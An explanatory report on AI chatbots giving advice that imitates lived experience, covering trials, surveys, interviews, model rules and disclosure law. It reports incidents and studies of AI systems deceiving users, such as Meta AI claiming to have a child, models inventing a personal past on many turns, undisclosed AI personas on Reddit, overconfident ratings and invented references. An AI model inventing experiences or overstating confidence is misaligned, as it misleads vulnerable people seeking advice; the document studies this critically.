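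Trials that measure people's wellbeing have mostly used easier comparisons. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) reviews many of them, including trials of older scripted chatbots. In one, young cancer survivors who used a chatbot called Vivibot saw their anxiety fall more by the fourth week than a group who received nothing. In another, Swiss students who used a chatbot for reflection and relaxation reported less stress and fewer symptoms of depression than students on a waiting list. The largest trial that it describes in detail, with 2,936 people, found that structured conversations about subjects such as gratitude produced modest short-term gains in mood and life satisfaction compared with a neutral conversation. Most of these structured conversations also made people keener to seek therapy from a human.

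As in the trials of peer workers, better results among chatbot users than among people on a waiting list don't show that the conversation is what helped, let alone that a chatbot is as good as a person. Researchers compared gratitude and self-affirmation exercises with and without a chatbot, and people felt much the same after both, which suggests that the exercise may account for most of the benefit. However, the researchers took no measurements beforehand, so they can't rule out that neither version had any effect.

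Researchers can compare AI help with human help over time when the outcome is clear. In one experiment that Vannoy and colleagues describe, people who had practised professional writing with AI later wrote better without it than people who had received personal feedback from professional editors. Looking at good examples written by AI helped as much as practising with it. But advice for a carer is harder to judge than a piece of writing, because the carer has to try it at home before anyone knows whether it was good.

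### Who judges, and what they can see

Very little of this research examines what happens when people use the advice in their daily lives. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, examined 286 studies. In 85 of them, people only rated chatbots' answers or supplied material for comparison, and another 52 involved no people. The other 149 did study people, but about half of those had fewer than 100 participants.

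Ratings of advice don't measure its results, such as whether a lock kept a man with dementia indoors or whether his wife slept. A rater may also favour advice that sounds sensible but that experienced carers have already tried and abandoned.

Judges with different knowledge can reach different conclusions about the same answers. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study in which Kim and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep with those of sleep specialists. Members of the public found ChatGPT's answers more helpful and more empathetic. Professionals also found them more empathetic, but found the specialists' answers more helpful. The professionals presumably noticed something about the content that the public missed, though they may also have preferred answers written the way they would write them.

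In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, violence from a partner or substance misuse rated replies from GPT-4 and Claude to accounts based on their own lives. The study compared only the two models and included no replies from other people who had been through the same thing. Ni and colleagues included human replies but did not use judges who had been through the experience themselves.

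### A trial that could settle the matter

A dementia charity could recruit people who had recently begun caring for a relative and randomly assign them to three groups. For three months, the first group would write to a current model with web search, the second to trained peer workers who had cared for a relative with dementia, and the third to people with the same training and hours but no experience of caring. Everyone would keep their usual care and be told truthfully who or what was answering.

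The second and third groups would differ mainly in lived experience, whose effect trials of human peer workers have rarely isolated. Comparing the third group with the first would show what a person without that experience adds. The researchers would ask each carer beforehand which kind of adviser they wanted, since Shi and colleagues' results suggest this preference could change how well the model does.

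The trial would need to be fairly large. In UPSIDES, the five-country trial of peer workers, their effect on hope was about 0.19 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people.

Three groups would therefore need nearly 1,200 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. That is only slightly more than the 1,023 who joined the larger of the two NEON trials of recovery stories.

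A week after each request for advice, the researchers would check whether the carer had tried it and whether it had worked or caused any trouble. They would also measure carers' distress, loneliness and sleep at the end. Experienced carers and dementia nurses would read a sample of the answers without knowing who wrote them and mark anything wrong, risky or missing. The advisers could write as much as they liked, because if carers had no time to read a long answer, the weekly checks would show that they hadn't tried the advice.

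Such a trial might find that the model solved as many practical problems as the peers but did less to relieve loneliness. A charity could then use the model for practical problems and peers for loneliness. If the peers did no better than the trained people without experience, the charity could recruit volunteers more widely. A trial conducted in writing would underestimate peers who help most by phone or in person, so it would be worth the cost to add a fourth group whose members could call or meet their peer worker.

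A year later, the researchers should also ask the carers whom they now turn to and whether they have answered anyone else's questions, since by then many of them would know something a new carer needs to hear.

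## Interviews, surveys and incidents from real use

Without a trial like that, evidence about advice in everyday life has to come from people who already ask models for it. Surveys show roughly how many people do this and the reasons they give. Interviews record what users liked and what they thought was wrong, and a few well-documented incidents show failures that no experimenter had planned.

### How many people ask, and why

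Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who asked AI for advice also had a friend they could have asked.

"Advice" in a survey can mean anything from which shoes to buy to how to live with a parent's death. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers only conversations in which people wanted a view on what to do next as well as information. These made up about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude. Within that 6%, health and wellness accounted for 27% of conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%, according to the University of Michigan's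 *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Many of these people could presumably have used advice from someone who had faced the same choice, but nobody has counted how many.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

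People give mostly practical reasons for using chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) describes a June survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% of whom used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Speed was the most common, at 28% of all adults, and 22% mentioned low cost. 18% wanted information about something they were uncomfortable discussing, which is more than half of those who used chatbots for health. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports a separate Gallup study in which about four in ten respondents had wanted help outside normal business hours, and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a health professional.

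These surveys covered why people used AI for health questions but not why they hadn't gone to a peer, though some of the same reasons probably apply. A support group may meet only once a month, and someone with a rare condition may not know anybody else who has it.

Among people who used chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% rated it lower. These ratings don't show whether users could tell good answers from bad ones. The same is true of the Italians who rated every answer about bowel cancer screening trustworthy.

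People are more pessimistic about chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots did lonely people more harm than good, and 23% thought the opposite, even though this age group is the most likely to use them for emotional support. They may know the drawbacks from experience, or they may think the harm happens to other people. In Gallup's international survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI affected their social lives.

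### Peer specialists and their clients in New Jersey

For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) worked with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, whose staff have themselves recovered from problems such as mental illness, addiction or unstable housing. That experience gives them more reason than most to think hard about what a model lacks. The organisation was interested in a language-model system to help its peer specialists, who would still be in the room, recommend activities, local services and government benefits.

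Many of the organisation's clients have little money, read with difficulty or rarely use computers, so the researchers explained the idea with comics. An introductory strip showed how developers train a language model. Other strips used a fictional peer specialist and client to show what the system could do, what information it would need, and how it would improve from feedback. After each story, participants discussed what might go well, what might go wrong and how to prevent it. The researchers then asked for comments on some risks and remedies they had thought of themselves, because people often find it frustrating to come up with ideas from scratch.

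Sixteen peer specialists and ten clients took part, mostly in small groups on Zoom. Specialists and clients met separately so they could speak freely. Peng and colleagues found three tensions in what the participants said.

Advice that suits people in general may not suit a person in a particular place. A peer specialist described recommendations for services a town or two away that no bus went to. Others pointed out that people who don't know where they will sleep tonight can't use advice to get eight hours' sleep, and that some clients have no phone to call the recommended number. The specialist who mentioned the buses had already asked a model about a housing authority. It gave two wrong web addresses, a street address that didn't seem to exist and a dead phone number.

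Participants also worried about trust. Clients might try the model because they trusted the peer specialist who introduced it, and then blame the specialist when it got something wrong. One specialist feared that a colleague would type in a guess at what a client needed instead of listening to the client. Clients' information can be dangerous if the wrong people see it, since it may include a criminal record or the fact that someone is in the country illegally. But learning to use the model together could make both the peer specialist and the client less afraid of it.

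The remaining tension was between saving time and keeping peer specialists in charge of their own work. Participants liked the idea of a model that drafted notes, filled in forms and explained benefit rules. One client who couldn't reach anyone at the Social Security office by phone thought a model could explain what to do. But a peer specialist who always consults the model first may lose confidence in what they know from experience, and new recruits might learn the software instead of the job.

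Peng and colleagues conclude that such systems need "lived-experience-in-the-loop". Developers often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks the system's output. Peng and colleagues argue that it matters who that person is. They want peer specialists and clients to help write the model's instructions, test it before launch, audit it afterwards and decide what it must not do. As an example of the last, one participant said that some chat systems respond to a suicidal message by calling the police, which makes the danger worse for some people. The researchers also want it to be clear during a session which suggestions came from the model and which from the peer.

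The argument is strongest for mistakes that only an insider would notice. A software engineer or a psychiatrist could read a recommendation for a free clinic and find nothing wrong with it, while a peer specialist would know about the bus service there. The argument is weaker for benefit rules, where a model that looks up the official documents may well be more accurate than a peer relying on memory. Peer specialists also have an interest in keeping their jobs, which is a reason to test their predictions, though it doesn't make them wrong. They told the researchers that the relationship itself is what helps people, but trials of peer support have so far provided only weak evidence for this.

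Except in a few stories, like the one about the housing authority, the participants were judging a system they had only seen in a comic. None of the ten clients had used generative AI during peer support, and five had never used it at all. The organisation had also committed to exploring the technology before the workshops began, so participants may have spent less time considering whether it should use a model at all.

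### What people with depression noticed

In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026) watched people use a chatbot instead of asking them to imagine one. All 17 participants, aged 18 to 66, had a clinician's diagnosis of major depression and had used chatbots before. Those who said how long they had lived with depression averaged nearly 12 years.

The researchers built a chatbot called Zenny on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and gave each person two to four tasks, such as asking Zenny for help with setting small goals, telling someone they trusted about their depression, getting out of the house more, or finding a new therapist. Nine also asked a question of their own. One had postpartum depression on top of her usual depression, and another was afraid of merging onto the freeway.

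Most participants thought Zenny was useful, and several found it comforting. One woman liked not having to worry about being judged, which she sometimes worries about even with a therapist or a friend. Another participant described it as "having a peer support person in your pocket". A third participant called it half of the puzzle, saying that depression is isolating and that a friend who tells you they are worried about you offers something a chatbot can't.

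The person who compared Zenny to a pocket-sized peer also has fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. Zenny recommended staying active without first asking whether anything might make that difficult. A real peer could make the same mistake, unless they had the same combination of conditions.

Other problems were harder to spot. Zenny suggested using an insurer's website to find a good therapist. One participant had tried this and knew that such sites mostly list whoever is in the network, without showing who is good. Another participant recalled that ChatGPT had once told her that about 80% of people with borderline personality disorder die by suicide. She realised this was wrong and guessed that it had confused attempts with deaths, but someone newly diagnosed might have believed it.

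Yoo and colleagues' participants were therefore doing some of what experienced judges would do in a better version of the imitation game, because they had enough experience to recognise advice that sounds reasonable but doesn't work. Worryingly, they are also the people who need such advice least. A person in the first month of depression has probably never tried the insurer's website, and so lacks the experience to judge advice to use it.

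Several participants wanted the chatbot to ask more questions before giving advice. One said they would trust it more if it first asked about their values and struggles, "even if it is giving me the same generic advice". Good advisers usually ask questions, but for this participant the questions would increase trust even if the answers didn't change the advice. A developer could exploit this without meaning to, because asking more questions would raise the chatbot's ratings.

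Participants also held back details that a chatbot would have needed to tailor its advice to them. They worried that companies might sell what they wrote, or that it might leak and ruin someone's reputation. Some worded their questions vaguely, used private browsing or signed up with a spare email address. Vague questions get general answers, so some of what people dislike about a model's advice may result from their own caution.

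Each session lasted about an hour, which is too short to find out whether participants got out of the house more. All of them had volunteered for research and already used chatbots, so the study didn't include people who would never discuss depression with a machine.

### Parents of autistic children, and a chatbot in the role of a peer

Zhang, Leung and colleagues gave 19 parents of autistic children in Hong Kong a chatbot called Allie to use at home for two weeks (*GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children*, 2026). Allie ran on GPT-4o and led parents through eight exercises. In one, parents recalled three good things that had happened. One mother mentioned her son's exam results and a relaxing evening with a television drama.

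Seventeen parents finished all the exercises. Their average wellbeing rose from 32.8 to 46.1 on a scale from 0 to 100 (p = 0.02), but depression, stress and health-related quality of life did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from Allie. Parents who sign up for help during a difficult time often feel better two weeks later even without help.

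Allie's instructions gave it the persona of a warm "peer-mentor", although it had never brought up a child. This hardly matters for the exercises, since anyone can ask a parent to recall three good things. But parents could also chat freely about their worries or their children's homework, where a real peer mentor could have drawn on their own experience as a parent. Parents asked for less repetition, more natural, colloquial Cantonese and more information specific to autism. The last request suggests that a friendly manner did not make up for missing knowledge.

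The study collected data only from parents, so it can't show whether the advice suited their children too.

### Simulated patients in medical research

Researchers planning medical studies in Britain are expected to consult patients. Patient panels tend to attract the same articulate volunteers, often from majority groups, whom some researchers call "frequent flyers". *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (Steele and colleagues, 2026) presents Panelyze, a tool built to address this problem. It uses language models to play a varied panel of patients, so that researchers can improve a plan before real patients see it. Steele and colleagues say it can produce insights from "lived experience" by computer.

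Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, object to that description. Three of them organise patient involvement for a living and the fourth is a member of the public. They call it a category error to treat a model's text as a stand-in for experience. They also think a simulated panel lets researchers avoid the work of finding the people who are missing, and that researchers learn less when nobody in the meeting can challenge them. Patients who take part can expect payment, recognition and some influence over the study, which researchers don't have to give a simulated patient.

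Their article is an opinion piece and reports no test of Panelyze. Wang and colleagues' experiments support part of its argument. When models answered as people with impaired vision, they often sounded more like outsiders imagining those people than like the people themselves. A simulated panel could therefore be least reliable about the groups researchers most want it for.

Lammons and colleagues accept that real panels are often unrepresentative, and that some researchers consult patients only as a formality. A model might still be useful for a first draft. It could point out problems that many people have written about, such as a leaflet full of jargon, or a trial with weekly hospital visits that will exclude people who can't get time off work. The danger is that a research team that has consulted twelve simulated patients may find it easy to skip the real ones.

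### The assistant that had a child at school

In April 2024 a member of a private Facebook group for New York parents asked about school programmes for children who are both gifted and disabled. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, replied that it had such a child, who had had a good experience in a particular city programme. When parents challenged it, the assistant apologised and said it was a language model with no experiences or children, 404 Media and the Associated Press reported.

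Meta had set the assistant to answer in groups when someone tagged it or when a question went unanswered for an hour. The company did not dispute what had happened, and said that the technology was new and might not always give the intended answer, and that it was working on improvements. The comments disappeared from the group.

The question asked for parents' experiences. In the text that models learn from, people who answer such questions usually start by mentioning their own child, so a model was likely to begin with a similar claim. The reply did the parents little harm because the name "Meta AI" appeared above it, and they knew at once that the child did not exist. Without the name, it would have looked like another family's recommendation of a school, and a parent might have given it the same weight as a real one.

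The incident also shows a less obvious drawback of having a machine answer questions that no one has answered yet. Someone who asks a group of parents about a rare experience may have to wait a day for the one member who has been through it. If a machine replies within the hour, that member may see that the question has an answer and scroll past.

### Tessa and the eating-disorder helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, ran a helpline staffed by a few employees and many volunteers. In March 2023, shortly after the employees voted to form a union, the charity told them it would close the helpline. It told volunteers it would move to Tessa, a chatbot on its website, but later said the chatbot was never meant to replace the helpline.

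At the end of May, days before the helpline closed, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted its replies. Tessa had recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week, cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh herself regularly. The charity at first doubted her account. After a psychologist, Alexis Conason, got similar replies, the charity took Tessa down on 30 May, but it still closed the helpline as planned.

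Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver a fixed course on body image, with replies that people had written in advance. People often cite it as an example of what happens when a language model replaces human supporters, which is not quite accurate. In a trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, published in 2022, those who used Tessa became somewhat less worried about weight and shape than women on a waiting list. Cass, the company that hosted Tessa, told National Public Radio that it had since added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. The charity that offered Tessa said nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it.

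The Tessa case is weak evidence of how a carefully tested language model would behave, and no evidence about claims of lived experience, since Tessa never claimed to have been ill. It is better evidence about supervision, because the public was using a different system from the one tested in the trial. The charity's experts could have caught the problem with a few questions if they had known the system had changed.

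Tessa's advice was also close to what an ordinary health website tells people who want to lose weight. It was dangerous because the people asking were likely to have an eating disorder. Maxwell recognised this straight away and said such advice could have killed her when she was ill. Volunteers who had recovered from an eating disorder would probably have recognised it too, which is a practical reason to have such people test a chatbot before it goes live.

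### Invented lives on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 the moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running accounts there that posted comments written by language models. Over about four months the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which the forum's rules forbid.

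Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers themselves contacted the moderators after the experiment ended. They argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it.

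The university confirmed the study. Its ethics committee had raised concerns beforehand, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers agreed not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands. Its chief executive later announced the site would do more to check that users are human.

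An early draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as ordinary users' comments. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the invented life stories, because the researchers varied whether the model had information about the person it was replying to but didn't compare the same argument with and without a made-up history. Longer or better-organised comments could account for much of the difference.

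The draft also said that no user had voiced suspicion that AI was writing the comments. This fits the Finnish imitation game, in which judges told to look for a machine still did no better than chance. On a forum where nobody is looking for AI, a model can invent a past without consequence, and the invented past seems to work as well as a real one.

The Zurich case is the most troubling of the three for people who want advice from experience, because it mixes false accounts with the real ones that peers and models both depend on. A man who was abused as a teenager may change how he thinks about his own life after reading another survivor's comment. If he then learns that a program wrote it, he has reason to doubt the next account too, even if that one is real. Developers who collect the forum's text to train a new model will also collect the invented survivor's story, with nothing to mark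 it as false.

### Estimating how often advice goes wrong

One confirmed case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and all three of these are well confirmed. It is much harder to say how common such failures are. The eating-disorder charity's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before Maxwell's complaint and that the charity had not seen replies like hers. If every one of those people would have recognised and reported bad advice, an absence of reports would be good evidence that it was rare. With no cases among *n* people, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the data, at the usual 95% level, is about 3 ÷ *n*. That is

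3 ÷ 2,500 = 0.12%.

But suppose only one user in fifty would have recognised the advice as dangerous and bothered to complain. The charity was then in effect hearing from 50 people, and the limit becomes

3 ÷ 50 = 6%.

The lack of complaints is also consistent with a problem fifty times as common. People with an active eating disorder may be especially unlikely to complain about advice to eat less. Many of the 2,500 users had presumably used Tessa before the new feature arrived or never asked it about weight, so even these limits are too optimistic.

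News reports have the opposite bias. Journalists wrote about the assistant that claimed to have a child because it was strange, and had no reason to write about parents who got a sensible answer. Interviews fall between the two. Yoo and colleagues' participants described good and bad answers from the same chatbot, but 17 people are too few to show how often either occurs.

Developers are in a better position because they hold the conversations. Anthropic has sorted a million of them by subject with a tool meant to protect users' privacy. A similar search could count how often a model claims to have had a child, an illness or a bereavement, since such claims are visible in the text. If one guidance conversation in 10,000 contained such a claim, a researcher who read 500 would almost certainly miss it, while an automated search of 50,000 would find about five on average.

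A search of this kind can't show whether the advice was any good, because transcripts end when the conversation does. If a woman asks whether to move her mother into a care home, the transcript won't show what happened to her mother afterwards.

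## How a model should signal what its advice does not rest on

A developer could search its stored conversations for phrases like "when my son was diagnosed" and train its model to stop writing them. Users would read fewer false stories, but they still wouldn't know what the rest of the advice was based on. A tip about skin powder might come from hundreds of patients, from one patient, or from the company that sells the powder, and could read the same in each case.

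### What a user could be told

A model can signal five things about its advice. The simplest is that it has no experience of its own. It can tell the new swimmer, "I've never had a stoma." This prevents a misunderstanding about who is speaking, but it doesn't help the swimmer decide whether to believe the tip about the filter sticker.

Knowing where the advice came from helps more with that decision. A model that has just searched the web can name the page, give its date and say whether the writer had a stoma. A model that answers from its training alone has usually lost this information, so when it writes "many people on stoma forums say", it may only be guessing where such advice tends to appear. It would be more honest to write "This is common advice, but I can't tell you whose", even if that sounds less impressive. If asked for references, the model may invent them, as ChatGPT did when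 it credited Collins with a book that apparently did not exist.

A model can also say how sure it is, but it should separate two kinds of doubt. It may not know a fact, such as whether the sticker fits a particular brand of bag. The manufacturer's instructions could settle that. Or the answer may vary from person to person, as with whether a bag comes loose in a sauna. In that case, the swimmer needs to know how much people's experiences differ and, if possible, what the difference depends on.

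Users rarely hear whose accounts are probably missing, such as those of people who gave up swimming after one bad afternoon and never wrote about it. A model can't determine what these people would have written, but its answer can state that their accounts are probably missing.

Finally, a model can say who the user could ask instead. It could, for example, name a helpline whose volunteers have stomas and suggest a question to ask them. This helps more than "Consider joining a support group", which leaves the user to find the group and work out what to ask.

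Saying "I've never had a stoma" makes a model's answer more honest, while stating the source of the advice and any doubts about it helps the user judge whether it is correct. A model could give all five signals and still give a bad tip.

### Models that invent a past

Models still invent lives for themselves, and how often they do it depends heavily on how the user talks. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) found almost no invented autobiography in scripted conversations where a user relied on the model more and more. But when the user described something they had lived through and invited the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it replies, made up a past on about 40% of turns. The inventions included pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood with a particular mother.

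The rate was still 22% under a plain assistant prompt, so the model was not just playing an assigned character. The rate fell from 39% to 1% when an added instruction ruled out any personal past. An unrelated instruction did not have this effect.

Chen's result comes from simulated users, so it doesn't show how often chatbots in general do this. But the conversations that produced the inventions resemble the way people ask for advice from experience. They say what happened to them and ask whether anyone else has been through it, as the parent did in the Facebook group where Meta's assistant claimed to have a child. Even the lower rate would add up quickly. If each of five such replies independently had a 22% chance of containing an invented past, the chance of at least one in the conversation would be

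1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71%.

With the added instruction and a rate of 1%, it would be about 5%. Real replies aren't independent, since a model that has mentioned a dog will probably mention it again, but the comparison shows roughly how much difference one sentence in a prompt can make. A company that offers a chatbot for grief or addiction has little excuse for leaving it out.

Testing a model with a single question will miss much of this behaviour. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had simulated users hold multi-turn conversations with leading models and looked for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour, such as building a relationship with the user. Most appeared only after several turns.

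Models also make claims about what it is like to be a model. *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that questioned the three chatbots as if they were therapy clients. The chatbots described their training as a chaotic childhood and their safety training as punishment by parents. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models which normally deny having any experience claimed it when prompted to focus on their own processing. GPT-4o usually answered that it had no "direct subjective experience", but under these prompts it described an "awareness of focusing purely on the act of focus itself".

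People disagree about whether any of those claims could be true, but GPT-4o has clearly never changed a stoma bag. The disclaimer should therefore be "I've never had a stoma", which is true whether or not a model can have experiences. "As an AI, I have no experiences" is a disputed philosophical claim that the swimmer didn't ask about, and users may stop believing it if the same model later describes its inner life.

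### Whether people use what a model tells them about its limits

A signal is useful only if it changes what people believe in the right cases. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, reports experiments measuring two ways this can fail. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it calculates. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

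Suppose a model answers 100 questions about stomas and gets 60 right. Its internal confidence averages 75% on the right answers, 42.5% on the wrong ones and 62% overall. A user who reads the answers is 85% confident in each one, which is 23 points above the model's average. This difference is a calibration gap. There is also a large discrimination gap, because the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones, while the model can do so fairly well. The ten Italians who rated every answer about bowel cancer screening trustworthy were in much the same position as this user.

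Steyvers and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, which the ordinary explanations had not conveyed.

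The wording of doubt also matters. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A model can therefore use "I" honestly to signal that its answer may be wrong, though saying "I was scared too" would claim an experience it never had.

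All this assumes that the model expresses doubt where it is most likely to be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and somewhat underconfident on the easiest ones, which is the opposite of what someone seeking advice needs. A model may hedge about whether stoma bags are waterproof, which everybody with a stoma knows, and sound certain about how a blind person should check the skin underneath.

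*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports a worse result for four families of open models, which anyone can download and run. When researchers asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer, the models rated a correct answer above a made-up one only about 28% to 36% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A user choosing between two such answers would do better to pick at random than to follow the models' ratings.

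The two studies tested different models and tasks, so their results needn't agree, but together they suggest that telling a model to say how sure it is isn't enough. Steyvers and colleagues used probabilities from inside the model instead of asking it to rate its own confidence. A model with web search can also base its stated confidence on things the user can check, such as whether a nursing society and three patients recommend the same thing or the tip comes from a single post.

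Developers can't check advice such as "You'll feel like yourself in a year" this way, because they have no correct answer with which to measure whether the model's confidence is justified. In such cases the model should say how much people's accounts differ and that it can't predict which of them the user's experience will resemble.

If longer explanations make people more confident regardless of accuracy, four sentences of caveats could raise a reader's confidence when they were meant to lower it. A good signal should therefore mostly replace words that are already in the answer. "Tasha, who swims with a stoma, covers the filter" is barely longer than "It is advisable to cover the filter", and it shows the swimmer whose experience the advice rests on.

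### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition barred models, by default, from misleading people, whether by making false statements or by withholding something that would change their understanding (OpenAI, 2025). Models could answer "how are you?" naturally, as long as nobody was likely to think they were human, but they could not tell white lies to make someone feel better. In OpenAI's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model must not assure him that she will. In conversations about mental health, models were also to avoid "pretending to know what the user is going through".

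Inventing a son to comfort a worried parent plainly breaks those rules. However, a developer that built a product on OpenAI's models could override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction, though not by implication. In OpenAI's example, a company tells the model to call itself Fred and to dodge questions about which model it runs on, and the model complies. OpenAI added that using its models to mislead people could still break its usage policies. So under that edition, the rule against lying would not by itself have stopped a company from creating "Maria, who has had a stoma for twelve years", though the company's contract with OpenAI might have.

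In the same edition, OpenAI sensibly told models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranked confident answers above hedged ones when they were right and below them when they were wrong. It asked for ordinary phrases such as "I think" and told models not to express their own uncertainty in percentages unless asked. A model can still say that 38.1% of patients in a survey were back at work within three months, because that number describes the patients and not the model's confidence.

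OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Explicit instructions can still override principles at the user's level of authority, where the 2025 edition put the rule against lying.

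Two smaller changes in 2026 show how hard it is to get the number of caveats right. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March update to one of ChatGPT's models that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and phrasing that interrupts a conversation. In August the company added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The two changes are compatible if the model drops uninformative caveats and keeps those that would change a decision. But a rater comparing two answers can more easily see that one has fewer caveats than judge which of the missing ones mattered.

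Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people apply to each other, ruling out even white lies. Companies may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. By those standards, Claude may play a widower when a novelist asks it to, but may not claim to be one to console a stranger.

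A developer's published rules only partly predict how its models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well models follow its Model Spec. The Spec covers everything from risky situations to style, so a high overall score wouldn't show that a model is honest about experience. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when the October 2026 edition came out, OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

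To show that it kept its promise, a company could publish the share of conversations about illness, grief or parenting in which its model claimed to have a human past. Based on Chen's experiment, the company could test this with users who share a story and invite the model to share one too.

### What the law requires

US federal, Californian and European rules now apply to parts of this problem. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists or has used the product. A bag manufacturer could break this rule if its chatbot promoted its adhesive with "I've worn this for six years and never had a leak". But the rule covers promotion, so it has little bearing on a general chatbot that invents a bereavement without trying to sell anything.

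California's companion-chatbot law has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, but not those that only do customer service. Operators must clearly tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours during a conversation.

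A similar duty in the European Union's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. Providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious.

Both disclosure laws cover who is speaking, but neither requires a model to say what its advice is based on. A chatbot with "AI" at the top of the screen could comply with both while telling a user that it has a stoma. The label on Meta's assistant let parents see that the child it claimed to have was invented, but an answer without the story would have been better for them.

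### Ignored warnings, empty referrals and requested fictions

People largely ignore general disclaimers, so many will doubt that signaling the limits of a model's advice can work. In a 2015 brain-imaging study of computer security warnings, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. It dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. ChatGPT shows all its users a standing reminder to check important facts, but because the reminder applies equally to every answer, it can't help them decide which answers to check.

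Developers also seem to be abandoning such disclaimers. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 26% of models' answers to medical questions included a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1% did in 2025. Some of the lost disclaimers were probably useless. But if a model never gives warnings, users can't take the lack of one as a sign that an answer is safe.

A specific signal, such as "I found only one person who had tried this", avoids most of this problem because it gives the reader new information in each answer and appears next to the claim it qualifies. The model should also leave out signals that would make no difference to the reader. For example, it can say that stoma bags are waterproof without adding that it has never had a stoma.

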